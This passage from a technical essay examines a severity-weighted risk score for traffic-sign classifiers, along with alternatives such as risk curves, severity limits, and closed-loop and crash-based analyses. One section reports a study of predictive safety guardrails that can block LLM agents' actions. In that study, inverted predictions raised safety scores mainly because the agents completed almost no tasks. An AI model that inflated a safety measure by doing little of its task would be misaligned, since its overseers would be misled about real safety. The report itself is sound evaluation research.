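More data would solve the estimation problem, but R would still average severe errors with minor ones. If a severe error counts 10 times as much as a minor one, weighted soft voting, with 11 severe and 24 minor errors on 6,315 images, has the same R as a system that made 13 severe and 4 minor errors would have, or one that made no severe errors and 134 minor ones.

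The second split of the German images contains a real tie of this kind. EfficientNetB0 made 16 severe and 25 minor errors, and weighted soft voting with GPT-4o's weights made 14 and 45. Both have 185 points, an R of 0.029 and a published safety score of 97.15%. A carmaker that saw only the score would have no reason to prefer either, even though soft voting made two fewer severe errors and 20 more minor ones.

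Whether this loss matters depends on how risk is defined. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives the expected value as an often-used definition, then a more general one from Kaplan and Garrick (1981). Their paper, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defines risk as a "set of triplets". Each triplet contains a scenario, its probability and its consequence, which answer the questions of what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be.

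They object that multiplying probability by damage equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They propose keeping the whole list and drawing it as a curve that shows the probability of exceeding each level of damage. If the probabilities are uncertain, they use a family of curves. A Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis (2025) takes the same position and calls the expected value a simple but insufficient definition of risk.

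For a classifier, the triplets are already there before the final addition. They are the cells of the matrix, each with a confusion, its joint probability and its severity weight. With three severity levels, the curve has only two steps, which separate the tied systems at once:

| System (second split) | Images with any weighted error | Images with a severe error |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.65% | 0.25% |
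| Weighted soft voting, GPT-4o weights | 0.93% | 0.22% |

The two curves cross, so neither system is better at every level of damage. Publishing these two percentages next to R takes one extra line.

### Averaging only the worst cases

Some risk analysts, especially in finance, want a single number that gives more weight to disasters. One such number is conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1% or 5%.

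The choice of percentage matters a great deal when there are only three possible losses. For the two tied systems:

| Worst share of images | EfficientNetB0 | Weighted soft voting, GPT-4o weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (this is R) | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 1% | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| 0.5% | 5.56 | 4.99 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 |

The worst 1% is about 63 images, which includes every weighted error that either system made. The result is therefore 100 times R, and the systems still tie. The worst 0.1% is about six images, all of them severe errors for both systems, so they tie again. The measure favours the system with fewer severe errors only between these two cutoffs.

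Conditional value at risk would be more useful if the losses varied more, say from a needless slowdown to a crash with several deaths. It would then distinguish the worst errors from bad ones, which a scheme with one top level can't do. But it relies on even fewer images than R does, so it makes the problem of small counts worse.

### The objection to net risk

Koopman and Widen (2024) raise a different objection, about who gets hurt and how. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, they argue that it is necessary but not enough for automated cars to cause less total harm than human drivers, and that the cars should also meet several other criteria.

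One of their invented examples is a fleet that halves the number of road deaths, but every person it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but cars that roll through Stop signs cause all the remaining ones. Koopman and Widen expect the public to reject both, despite the lives saved. They give several reasons:

- Total harm can fall while one group, such as pedestrians or road workers, faces more danger than before.
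- Courts judge the case in front of them. A driver who has saved a thousand lives is still liable for running a red light and killing someone.
- US regulators usually act on a specific dangerous behaviour, not on a car's overall record. Tesla, for example, had to recall cars that didn't come to a full stop at Stop signs.
- Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one faulty update could cause many severe crashes before the company withdraws it.

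They also doubt that anyone can measure net risk early enough. They put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher.

A sign classifier's risk score can likewise hide a shift of danger from some people to others. Suppose an update to the first toy classifier raises its misread Stop signs from 2 to 5, lowers its misread 30s from 4 to 0 and leaves the ten minor errors unchanged. R improves from 0.07 to 0.06, but people at junctions with Stop signs now face two and a half times as many misreadings.

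### The reply from decision theory

A decision theorist can answer that averaging is sound and the costs in these examples are wrong. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if minimising an expected cost. These costs needn't be measured in money or injuries. Someone who considers a crash with ten deaths more than ten times as bad as a crash with one can give it a higher cost, and the expected cost will reflect that aversion. If one missed Stop sign is worse than ten needless slowdowns, the weight of 10 is too low.

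Under the theory, the expectation also has to include uncertainty about the error rates, so an error that never appeared in the test still counts as possible. VGG16 made no severe errors on the Arabic signs in the test. If we start its severe-error count at half an image instead of zero, as in the intervals above, severe errors add about 5 points to the 19 points from minor errors.

This reply works if the costs include everything that matters. The weights in R can't, because they depend only on the true sign and the classifier's answer. Suppose 20 cars each misread a different Stop sign over a year, or 20 cars misread the same one on the morning after an update. R is the same in both cases. Anyone who thinks the second is worse can't express this by changing the severity weight, because both cases consist of 20 errors of the same kind. The school bus example has the same structure, since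 people object to the pattern of victims.

An expected loss calculated for the whole fleet over a year could include such patterns. Koopman and Widen's examples are therefore stronger objections to summing separate errors, and to counting only deaths, than to using expected loss in general. Their point about negligence is harder to include in an expected loss. If it is wrong to let a car run red lights however many lives it saves elsewhere, then no finite penalty can express that judgement, and a rule fits it better.

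Delseny and colleagues raise a more practical concern about a proposal to define a model's safety as its expected harm. They note that the aviation standard uses severity levels and frequencies instead. They would like a formal definition that keeps the link to severity, so that engineers could still express familiar requirements such as a safety margin.

### A separate limit or a larger weight?

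The aviation guidance that Delseny and colleagues describe limits how likely failures may be at each level of severity. The more severe the failure, the rarer it must be, and an excellent record on minor failures doesn't raise the limit for severe ones. The equivalent for a classifier is a limit on its rate of severe errors, separate from R.

A larger weight makes each severe error count more, but a system can still offset one by avoiding enough minor errors (100 of them at a weight of 100). A larger weight also makes R noisier, because more of the total comes from severe errors, which have the smallest count. For weighted soft voting, the typical chance variation in R is about 17% of its value at a weight of 1, 25% at a weight of 10 and 30% at a weight of 100.

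A limit has the opposite weaknesses. It treats a system just below the threshold as acceptable and one just above it as unacceptable, and it gives no credit for going from 12 severe errors to 2. Used alone, it also permits any number of minor errors.

A limit on severe errors is no less sensitive to chance. Suppose that a carmaker allows severe errors on at most 0.2% of images, which is 12 errors in 6,315. Weighted soft voting passes on the first split with 11 and fails on the second with 14. To be 95% confident that the true rate is within the limit, the carmaker would have to apply the limit to the upper confidence bound on the rate instead of the raw count. A system could then make at most six severe errors, and none of the nine systems would pass. With 11 errors, weighted soft voting can only support a claim that its true rate is below 0.29%.

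A carmaker can combine the two tools by first rejecting every system whose upper bound exceeds the limit, then choosing the remaining system with the lowest R. Making fewer minor errors then can't compensate for exceeding the limit on severe ones, but systems within the limit can still improve their ranking by lowering R.

A single limit on all severe errors could still leave them concentrated on one sign, so the carmaker might add limits for particular signs, such as Stop. However, there may be too few test images of each sign to check these limits. For a class with 60 test images and no severe errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the severe error rate, even if all the images count as independent. When a model's uncertainty is much greater than the acceptable risk, Delseny and colleagues advise adding an independent safeguard to the system. For a Stop sign, this could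 be a map that marks the junction, or software that makes the car approach every junction ready to give way.

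## Does a lower risk score mean fewer accidents?

A carmaker that rejects systems with too many severe errors, then picks the remaining one with the lowest R, gets the best classifier by its own standard. Whether its cars crash less depends on several steps between a classification error and an injury.

### From a misreading to an injury

The table follows one car for a year, with invented numbers:

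| Step | Chance | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| The car meets a Stop sign | | 5,000 |
| It misreads the sign for long enough to matter | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| It drives on without stopping | 1 in 2 | 2.5 |
| Another road user is in its path | 1 in 10 | 0.25 |
| Neither of them avoids the collision | 1 in 5 | 0.05 |
| The collision injures someone | 1 in 2 | 0.025 |

This comes to one injury in 40 years of driving. If a better classifier halves the misreadings and nothing else changes, the injuries halve too. But suppose the carmaker trusts the new classifier enough to let the car approach junctions faster, and the chance that neither road user avoids the collision rises to 1 in 2. The car then causes about 0.031 injuries a year, a quarter more than before, even though R has halved. A safety driver who hasn't seen a mistake for weeks will probably also watch the road less closely.

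*Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (De Gelder and colleagues, 2021) splits the risk of an automated car into exposure, controllability and severity, the factors that engineers grade under ISO 26262. Exposure is how often the car gets into a situation, which here is meeting a Stop sign while traffic is crossing. Controllability covers what the car and the people around it do to prevent harm.

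R has no separate term for any of these. It uses the test set's class mix as a proxy for exposure, and a single severity weight for everything that happens after the misreading.

### Combining the classifier with the controller

Engineers can explicitly model how the controller, the software that decides how the car moves, affects safety. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) use a confusion matrix and a controller to calculate the probability that the car meets a safety requirement. They write the requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen.

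In their example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells, with a stretch of pavement next to cell 57. If a pedestrian is standing there, the car must stop in cell 56. If there is only an object or nothing at all, it must not stop in that cell. It must never stop in an earlier one. At every time step, the classifier says what is on the pavement, and the controller believes it:

- If the answer is "nothing", the car speeds up by one unit until it reaches its top speed.
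- If the answer is "object", it slows down by one unit until its speed is 1.
- If the answer is "pedestrian", it follows a plan that brings it to a halt in cell 56.

The confusion matrix is also invented, and much worse than that of a modern network:

| Truly on the pavement | Answer: pedestrian | Answer: object | Answer: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
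| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Fix what is really on the pavement, say a pedestrian.
2. List every state the car can be in, where a state is a cell and a speed.
3. For each state and each possible answer, look up the controller's next move.
4. Give that move the conditional rate of the answer. If several answers lead to the same move, add their rates.

With $q_{ij}$ again for the conditional rates, the probability of going from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

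$$\Pr(s \to s') = \sum_{j\,:\,K(s,j)=s'} q_{ij}$$

where $K(s,j)$ is the state that the controller chooses after answer $j$. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. A program called a model checker then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that meet the requirement.

Speed turns out to matter enormously. If the car's top speed is 1, it can stop within a single step, so only the last answer counts and it stops for the pedestrian with a probability of 10/15, or 67%. A car that starts at speed 10 covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells while braking, exactly the distance to cell 56, so it has to brake at every step. In the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "object" will slow it down, but the tenth answer has to be "pedestrian":

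$$\left(\frac{12}{15}\right)^{9}\times\frac{10}{15} \approx 0.089$$

(The paper misprints the result, 0.0895, as 0.895.) The slow car stops for the pedestrian two times out of three, and the fast car about one time in eleven. Both cars use the same classifier, so they have the same R on the same test set.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's recall, the share of real pedestrians it recognises, and its precision, the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. Engineers usually favour recall when safety is at stake. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for pedestrians, but precision fell, so the car also stopped more often for objects or for nothing. The requirements forbid both failing to stop for a pedestrian and stopping unnecessarily, so maximising recall alone couldn't satisfy them all.

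Their formula for the confusion matrix shows the size of the trade-off. For the slow car, a classifier with 60% recall and 90% precision stops for 60% of pedestrians and stops needlessly on 3.3% of stretches of pavement without one. With 90% recall and 60% precision, the figures are 90% and 30%. If one stretch in 100 has a pedestrian, the second classifier misses 0.3 fewer pedestrians per 100 stretches but makes 26.4 more needless stops. It is the better choice if missing a pedestrian is more than 88 times as bad as a needless stop. If only one stretch in 1,000 has a pedestrian, that threshold rises to 888 times. The better choice therefore depends on how often pedestrians appear as well as on how bad each error is.

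The model assumes that the pedestrian never moves, that nobody else reacts to the car, and that the classifier's error rate is the same at every distance. It also assumes that each classification is independent of the previous one.

### Errors that come in runs

The last assumption can change the result by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian and its camera takes five pictures while there is still time to brake. The classifier misses pedestrians in 2% of pictures, and the car hits the pedestrian only if it misses all five. If the errors are independent, the probability of a collision is $0.02^5$, or about 1 in 300 million. In practice, whatever hid the pedestrian in one picture, such as darkness or a parked van, is often still there in the next, which makes a collision more likely.

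Let $r$ be the chance that a miss is followed by another miss. The probability of missing all five is then $0.02 \times r^4$:

| Chance that a miss is followed by another | Chance of missing all five pictures |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 1 in 312,500,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 800 |
| 90% | 1 in 76 |
| 100% | 1 in 50 |

All four classifiers miss 2% of the pictures, so they have the same expected confusion matrix and the same R.

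Runs of errors are worse than scattered ones for a car that needs only one right answer, but better for a car that needs several in a row. The fast car in the Markov chain example needed ten suitable answers in a row, and scattered errors kept interrupting its braking, so it stopped only 9% of the time. If the classifier always repeated its first answer, the car would stop whenever that answer was "pedestrian", which is 67% of the time.

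An engineer can model runs of errors in a Markov chain by including in the state whether the classifier's last answer was correct. This requires separate error rates for pictures that follow a correct answer and pictures that follow a wrong one. The engineer has to measure these rates on video in its original order, because a confusion matrix doesn't record the order of the pictures.

A fatal crash shows what information shuffling would lose. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reports that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 45 miles per hour, and firm braking at 7 m/s² would have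 stopped it in about 30 metres.

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane as likely to continue along that lane. As a result, the system repeatedly failed to predict that she would enter the car's path, even though it had tracked her moving steadily towards it.

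A table of single-frame errors would record some frames as "pedestrian read as vehicle" and others as "pedestrian read as bicycle". Cheng and colleagues' penalties treat reading a pedestrian as a vehicle as milder than reading her as empty background, but this crash was fatal even though the system detected an object throughout. Much of the danger came from the label changing, since a consistent wrong label would at least have preserved the record of her movement.

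The crash also had causes outside the classifier. The system detected the danger about 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid needless braking after false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency, but she was looking down until about a second before impact.

### Errors that later answers can correct

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the Markov chain method to TaxiNet, a real network in an experimental Boeing system. TaxiNet uses pictures of an airport taxiway to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is heading. The analysis is "closed-loop" because each steering decision changes the aircraft's position, and so the next picture.

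They sorted the estimates into five positions and three headings and built the confusion matrices from 11,108 images. This is the one for heading:

| True heading | Answer: straight | Answer: left | Answer: right | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

The aircraft fails if it moves more than 8 metres from the centre line, which takes it off the taxiway, or if it turns more than 35 degrees. The paper graphs the resulting probabilities but also prints the model, so readers can work out the first steps by hand.

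An aircraft on the centre line that is heading straight should keep going straight. Because of errors in position and heading, the controller steers it right in 26.6% of cases and left in 12.1%. After a left turn, the network usually classifies the new heading correctly, and the controller turns the aircraft further left only about once in 23,000 cases. After a right turn, the network misclassifies the heading as "left" in 10.7% of images, and the controller turns the aircraft further right in 3.7% of cases. In this coarse model, that second turn exceeds 35 degrees, so the probability of failing within the first two decisions is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%, and nearly every failure is to the right.

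This is a problem for any fixed severity weight. If the network reads "straight" as "left", the aircraft turns right, and how dangerous that is depends on how well the network recognises a right heading. If Boeing retrained the network to recognise right headings better, the same error in the first row of the matrix would do less harm. R adds up the errors as if each did a fixed amount of harm, but in a closed loop the harm from one error depends on the rates of the others.

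Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, which rejects an image if the activity inside the network matches patterns associated with large errors. The system then takes another image, and gives up after ten rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 70% without the guard. Repeating the two-step calculation with the new rates lowers the probability of an early failure from 1% to about 0.4%.

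They report that the system very rarely gives up. If each picture has a 17.9% chance of rejection, independently of the others, the chance of ten rejections in a row is about 1 in 30 million. But low sun or a dirty lens could spoil all ten pictures, making the chance much closer to 17.9%.

They state that their analysis assumes representative, independently drawn images and conditions that stay the same over time. They also calculated confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but couldn't go beyond a setting of four time steps within their two-hour limit. The intervals leave out any confusion that never occurred in the data, such as reading a left heading as "right". By the rule of three, the true rate of this confusion could be as high as 3/2,101, or 0.14%. At that rate, the chance of turning further left after a left turn would be about 20 times as high, though still below 0.1%.

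### Checking the calculation against simulated crashes

A calculated probability is useful only if it matches what happens when the car drives. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes automatically when the YOLO11 network detects it.

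Since a network detects a nearby obstacle more easily than a distant one, they use a separate detection rate for each range of distances, and they give each rate an interval instead of a single value:

1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. They calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. With 20 bins, an overall confidence of 95% requires 99.75% in each.
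3. They widen each interval, because the detection rate also changes between the near end and the far end of a bin. To estimate by how much, they fit a smooth curve to all the data.

The model checker then returns a range for the probability that the car stops in time. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that this range contains the true probability with the chosen confidence if the widening in the third step is large enough.

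The detection rates came from 500 drives towards the obstacle at a constant 6 metres per second, which produced 181,000 records. In another 500 drives, the braking system controlled the car, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed 330 times, which gives a 95% interval of 62% to 70% for the crash probability. The car had to stop at least 5 metres short of the obstacle. Braking at once would have required about 4.4 m/s², but a car that first detected the obstacle at 30 metres would have needed 8 m/s², so detecting it late was almost as bad as not detecting it at all.

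The calculated range contained the observed result for every bin width they tried. They also tested a method that Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray published in 2023, which uses a confusion matrix for each distance but no confidence intervals. That method's range never contained the true probability, so splitting the confusion matrix by distance was not enough to produce a trustworthy figure, even in a simulator with one car and one obstacle.

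The new method is more reliable partly because its ranges are wide, especially with large bins, and a very wide range is little help in judging whether a car is safe enough. Some of its assumptions are also doubtful. The confidence intervals treat the 181,000 records as independent, but they come from only 500 approaches, about 362 from each. The model also draws each detection at a given distance independently of earlier ones, so it can't represent an obstacle that the network keeps missing.

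### Measuring how hard the car would have to brake

A team can also skip the controller and ask what each error would demand of the car. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, do this with recordings of real traffic. For an object that the system missed, they calculate the hardest braking that would have been necessary at any moment to avoid hitting it. If neither vehicle is accelerating, this is

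$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(D - \Delta v\,t)}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the car is closing in, $D$ is the distance and $t$ is the reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. A car closing in at 15 metres per second on an object 40 metres away would have to brake at 3.2 m/s². At 20 metres, it would need 7.3 m/s². Kaul and colleagues class anything below 2 m/s² as safe, 4 m/s² or more as critical, and more than 6 m/s² as imminent danger.

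Another measure, used for phantoms (objects that the system reports but that aren't there), is the average braking multiplied by the time the phantom lasts. In one recording, a phantom stayed ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The car would never have needed to brake hard for it, but the total came to 7.2 metres per second of lost speed, or 26 km/h. A third measure is the sideways acceleration the car would need to steer around the object.

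They tested three detection systems on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, and counted tracks, so that an object missed in many successive frames counts once. By the braking measure, 70% to 84% of the tracks of missed objects were in the safe zone. The results for cars in the validation scenes show how differently a count of errors and their consequences can rank the systems:

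| System | Missed cars | Critical missed cars | Phantom cars | Total needless loss of speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

AB3DMOT reported fewer phantoms than CenterPoint but caused 50% more needless braking, because its phantoms lasted longer or called for more braking. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms, but missed the most cars, including the most critical ones. (All three ran at the same detection threshold, and another threshold could change the comparison.)

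Missing even a critical car was usually harmless, because about 90% of these cars were outside the test car's path, with a median sideways distance of more than 20 metres. If that share holds for AB3DMOT, about 70 of its 3,252 missed cars (roughly 2%) were both critical and in the test car's path.

The total also depends heavily on the test used to decide whether a collision is possible. Under the main test, a collision is possible if the two vehicles could meet when both accelerate, brake or swerve within normal limits. This test gave 2,946 critical missed objects across cars and trucks and all three systems. A stricter test, which follows one predicted path for each vehicle, gave 47. The stricter test may miss collisions that a later manoeuvre would cause, so the true number could be higher than 47.

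If 98% of the misses are harmless but all have the same severity weight, a system could lower its R considerably by detecting more parked cars and distant traffic, without preventing any crashes. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding failures worth a closer look, but state that the measures are unsuitable for certifying safety. The recordings show how the car drove, so nobody can tell from them how it would have reacted to the missed object.

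### Adding the chance and severity of injury

Braking effort still doesn't measure what happens if the car doesn't brake. In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) propose a safety score that includes the likely injuries. They multiply each object's criticality, which is based mainly on how soon the car would reach it, by its severity. Both values range from 0 to 1. An object the car would hit in 2.5 seconds has a criticality of about 0.5, while one it would hit in 1 second has a criticality close to 1.

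For pedestrians, the severity comes from a formula that other researchers fitted to a large set of real accidents. With the car's speed $V$ in km/h and the pedestrian's age $A$, the probability of a serious injury is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = -2.9893 + 0.0013\,V^2 + 0.0286\,A$$

For a 40-year-old, this gives 34% at 30 km/h and 80% at 50 km/h, so failing to detect the same pedestrian is much worse at the higher speed.

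Gamerdinger and colleagues then convert the probabilities into severities, which loses some information. If the probability of a serious injury is below 50%, they predict no harm to the pedestrian and assign a severity below 0.4. They therefore predict no harm to the 40-year-old with a 34% chance of serious injury, whereas an expected-harm calculation would use the 34% directly.

The score also accounts for how two kinds of error interact. A missed car in the next lane is less dangerous if the system has located its own lane correctly, because the car will probably stay in that lane. If the system has misplaced the lane and the missed car is inside it, the score drops further.

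The score was tested on DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated accidents, and reportedly identified dangerous errors that the usual performance measures missed. That supports using it to sort errors. However, the score is calculated from closing times, speeds and object types, so it is bound to react to them. Showing that it predicts crashes would require comparing the crash rates of systems with better and worse scores.

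### When better predictions don't make a system safer

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that test by measuring how language-model agents behaved with and without a predictive guardrail. These agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by using tools or controlling a simulated body. The guardrail is a second model that forecasts whether a planned action will break a safety rule, so it works as a classifier with the answers "risky" and "not risky".

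The experiment compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction and ignore it, and agents whose actions the guardrail could block. Four models did office-style digital tasks and household tasks in a simulator. The digital tasks have a safety score from 0 to 100 for staying within the rules. For the household tasks, the table gives the percentage of runs that were both completed and confirmed as safe. Higher is better for both.

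| Agent | Digital, no predictions | Digital, with blocking | Household, no predictions | Household, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 85.10 | 22.98 | 22.36 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 72.20 | 20.38 | 32.98 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 74.50 | 28.29 | 21.15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 78.29 | 27.50 | 26.00 |

Blocking improved safety for all four agents in the digital tasks but for only one in the household tasks. Compared with using no predictions, it also required about six times as much text processing in the digital tasks and three times as much in the household tasks.

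Small differences in the household results may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of confirmed safe completions was 27.5% when no predictions were available and 22.0% when it could ask for them. It never asked, so the predictions can't have caused the 5.5-point drop. Its 1.5-point drop with blocking is therefore not evidence of harm, though the changes for Gemini-3.7-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash are larger.

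In the most revealing experiment, Zhao and colleagues altered the predictions. With normal predictions and blocking, Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.1 for safety and 82.4 for task completion in the digital tasks. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score rose to 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has fewer opportunities to break a rule. They also replaced the predictions with the results of trying each action in an isolated copy of the environment, which should be much more accurate. The safety score was then 84.7, slightly lower than with normal predictions.

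So a worse classifier produced a higher safety score, and a better one made almost no difference. The same could happen with a car whose sign classifier kept reporting Stop signs that weren't there. The car might have fewer fast collisions because it hardly moved, and anyone who looked only at collisions would credit the classifier.

Zhao and colleagues also found that predictors with fairly high overall accuracy could miss many of the risky actions. A severity weight for missed risks would correct that, but it wouldn't make an agent use the warnings properly. The outcomes here are rule violations in test environments, so they are only a rough guide to accidents on the road.

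### What a test against real accidents would take

None of these studies compares a confusion-matrix risk score with recorded accidents. Cleaveland and colleagues counted crashes, but only in a simulator and for a single detector. Gamerdinger and colleagues' score uses an injury formula based on recorded accidents, but those records show how badly cars injure pedestrians and don't link any crash to a classifier's error rates. A lower R plausibly leads to fewer accidents if nothing else about the car changes, but this is untested.

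The invented chain at the start of the section shows roughly how large a test would have to be. The car with the original classifier had 0.05 collisions a year because of misread Stop signs, and halving R would reduce this to 0.025 if the other steps stayed the same. With 100 cars in each group, a year of driving would produce about 5 collisions in one group and 2 or 3 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 800 cars in each, we would expect 40 and 20. The difference would typically vary by about 8 by chance, so a gap of 20 would be fairly convincing.

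Both groups would need the same controller and similar routes, and investigators would have to replay the recordings of each collision to find out whether a misread sign contributed. They could get an answer sooner by also counting the times a car failed to stop at a Stop sign. In the invented chain, this happens 50 times as often as a collision, so 16 cars in each group would give the same expected counts of 40 and 20. This count would show whether a lower R changes how the cars drive, but investigators would still have to assume that fewer missed stops lead to fewer injuries.

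## Can risk scores be compared across models and test sets?

Such a trial needs two classifiers and a good reason to believe that one has half the R of the other. The comparison is fair if both classify the same images, choose from the same list of signs, and are scored with the same severity matrix and weights. Any difference in R then comes only from their answers, although chance still affects it when severe errors are few. Changing any of these four can change R, even for a single network.

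People often want to compare figures that don't meet these conditions, such as a carmaker's own result and a published one, or results for two countries' road signs.

### What 1/(1+R) does to a difference

On the German evaluation images, AlexNet had a weighted total of 605 points and EfficientNetB0 had 197, so AlexNet's R is about three times as high. Their published safety scores of 91.26% and 96.98% look much closer because the score is 1/(1+R), which is almost the same as 1 − R when R is small. The risk therefore shows only in the distance from 100%, which is 8.7 percentage points for AlexNet and 3.0 for EfficientNetB0.

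This shortcut fails when R is large, because the safety score then falls more slowly as R rises. When Gao and colleagues increased the size of their stronger attack on the German signs, AlexNet's R rose from 1.18 to 1.33, but its safety score fell by only 2.9 points, from 45.90% to 42.99%. The same increase in R would lower EfficientNetB0's score on clean images by about 12 points.

Averaging safety scores can reverse the ranking given by average risk. Suppose one system has an R of 0 in dry weather and 1 in rain, while a second has an R of 0.4 in both. If both kinds of weather are equally common, the second system has the lower average risk, 0.4 against 0.5, but the first has the higher average safety score, 75% against 71.4%. Averaging R first and then converting the result to a safety score avoids this reversal.

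The size of the gap also depends on the unit in which someone writes the weights, even though AlexNet's R remains three times EfficientNetB0's in every row of this table:

| Weights (minor / severe) | AlexNet's safety score (%) | EfficientNetB0's safety score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 1 | 99.05 | 99.69 | 0.6 |
| 1 / 10 | 91.26 | 96.97 | 5.7 |
| 10 / 100 | 51.07 | 76.22 | 25.2 |
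| 100 / 1,000 | 9.45 | 24.27 | 14.8 |

A claim that one classifier is "six points safer" than another means little without the weights. The ratio of the two R values is more informative because it doesn't depend on the unit.

### The score of a classifier that never looks

VGG16 has a safety score of 96.02% on the German signs and 99.65% on the Arabic ones. Gao and colleagues used the weights 0, 1 and 10 for both, but the images, the signs and the severity matrices differ. Scoring a classifier that always gives the same answer, whatever the image, is one way to see how much the matrices matter.

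For each dataset, the 2025 paper prints an extract of the severity matrix with five signs. The following scores assume that all five are equally common. With the German extract, a classifier that always answers "Danger" makes a minor error on the two speed limits and a level 0 error on Stop and "Go right". Its R is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.4, which gives a safety score of 71%. With the Arabic extract, "straight or right" and "straight or left" tie as the best fixed answer. Either one causes one severe error and three minor ones, so R is (10 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 2.6 and the safety score is 28%.

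The full matrices and the real class mixes would give different values, but the extracts show that the two scales differ. A score of 70% would be worse than a classifier could get on the five German signs without looking at them, but it would be a strong result on the five Arabic ones. Scores are easier to interpret when the reader knows this baseline.

### The zero point in the PhysioNet Challenge

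The organisers of the PhysioNet Challenge 2020 built such a reference point into their score. Teams wrote programs that diagnose heart problems from electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The score covers 27 diagnoses, and one recording can have several. *Classification of 12-lead ECGs*, by Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues, describes the score. Cardiologists filled in a matrix of rewards, giving a wrong diagnosis more credit if it would lead to similar treatment or carry a similar risk to the correct one. Unlike with R, a higher score is better.

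If $x_k$ is the set of true diagnoses for recording $k$ and $y_k$ the set that the program reports, the raw score is

$$s = \sum_k \frac{1}{|x_k \cup y_k|}\sum_{i\in x_k}\sum_{j\in y_k} w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the reward for reporting $j$ when $i$ is true. The divisor counts the different diagnoses that are true, reported or both, so every unnecessary guess dilutes the credit. For a patient whose only diagnosis is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, the published rewards (rounded to one decimal place) work out as follows:

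| The program reports | Credit |
|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.00 |
| Atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter | 0.75 |
| Every diagnosis on the list | 0.39 |
| Atrial flutter, a related rhythm | 0.25 |
| Normal rhythm | 0.10 |

The reward matrix is symmetric, so reporting a normal rhythm for a patient with atrial fibrillation earns the same 0.10 as reporting atrial fibrillation for a healthy patient. Cheng and colleagues, however, deliberately penalized missed pedestrians and false alarms differently.

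The organisers then rescaled the raw score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s - s_{\text{normal}}}{s_{\text{perfect}} - s_{\text{normal}}}$$

A perfect program scores 1 and a program that always answers "normal" scores 0. The winning team scored 0.533 and the tenth-place team scored 0.359, according to *Classification of 12-lead ECGs* (Reyna, Perez Alday and colleagues, 2020), a shorter conference paper with the same main title.

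The zero point depends on how many patients are healthy. Suppose that every patient has either a normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation, and that a program recognises 90% of the normal recordings and 60% of the others. Its error rates never change, but its score does:

| Share of normal recordings | Score |
|---|---|
| 17% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.20 |
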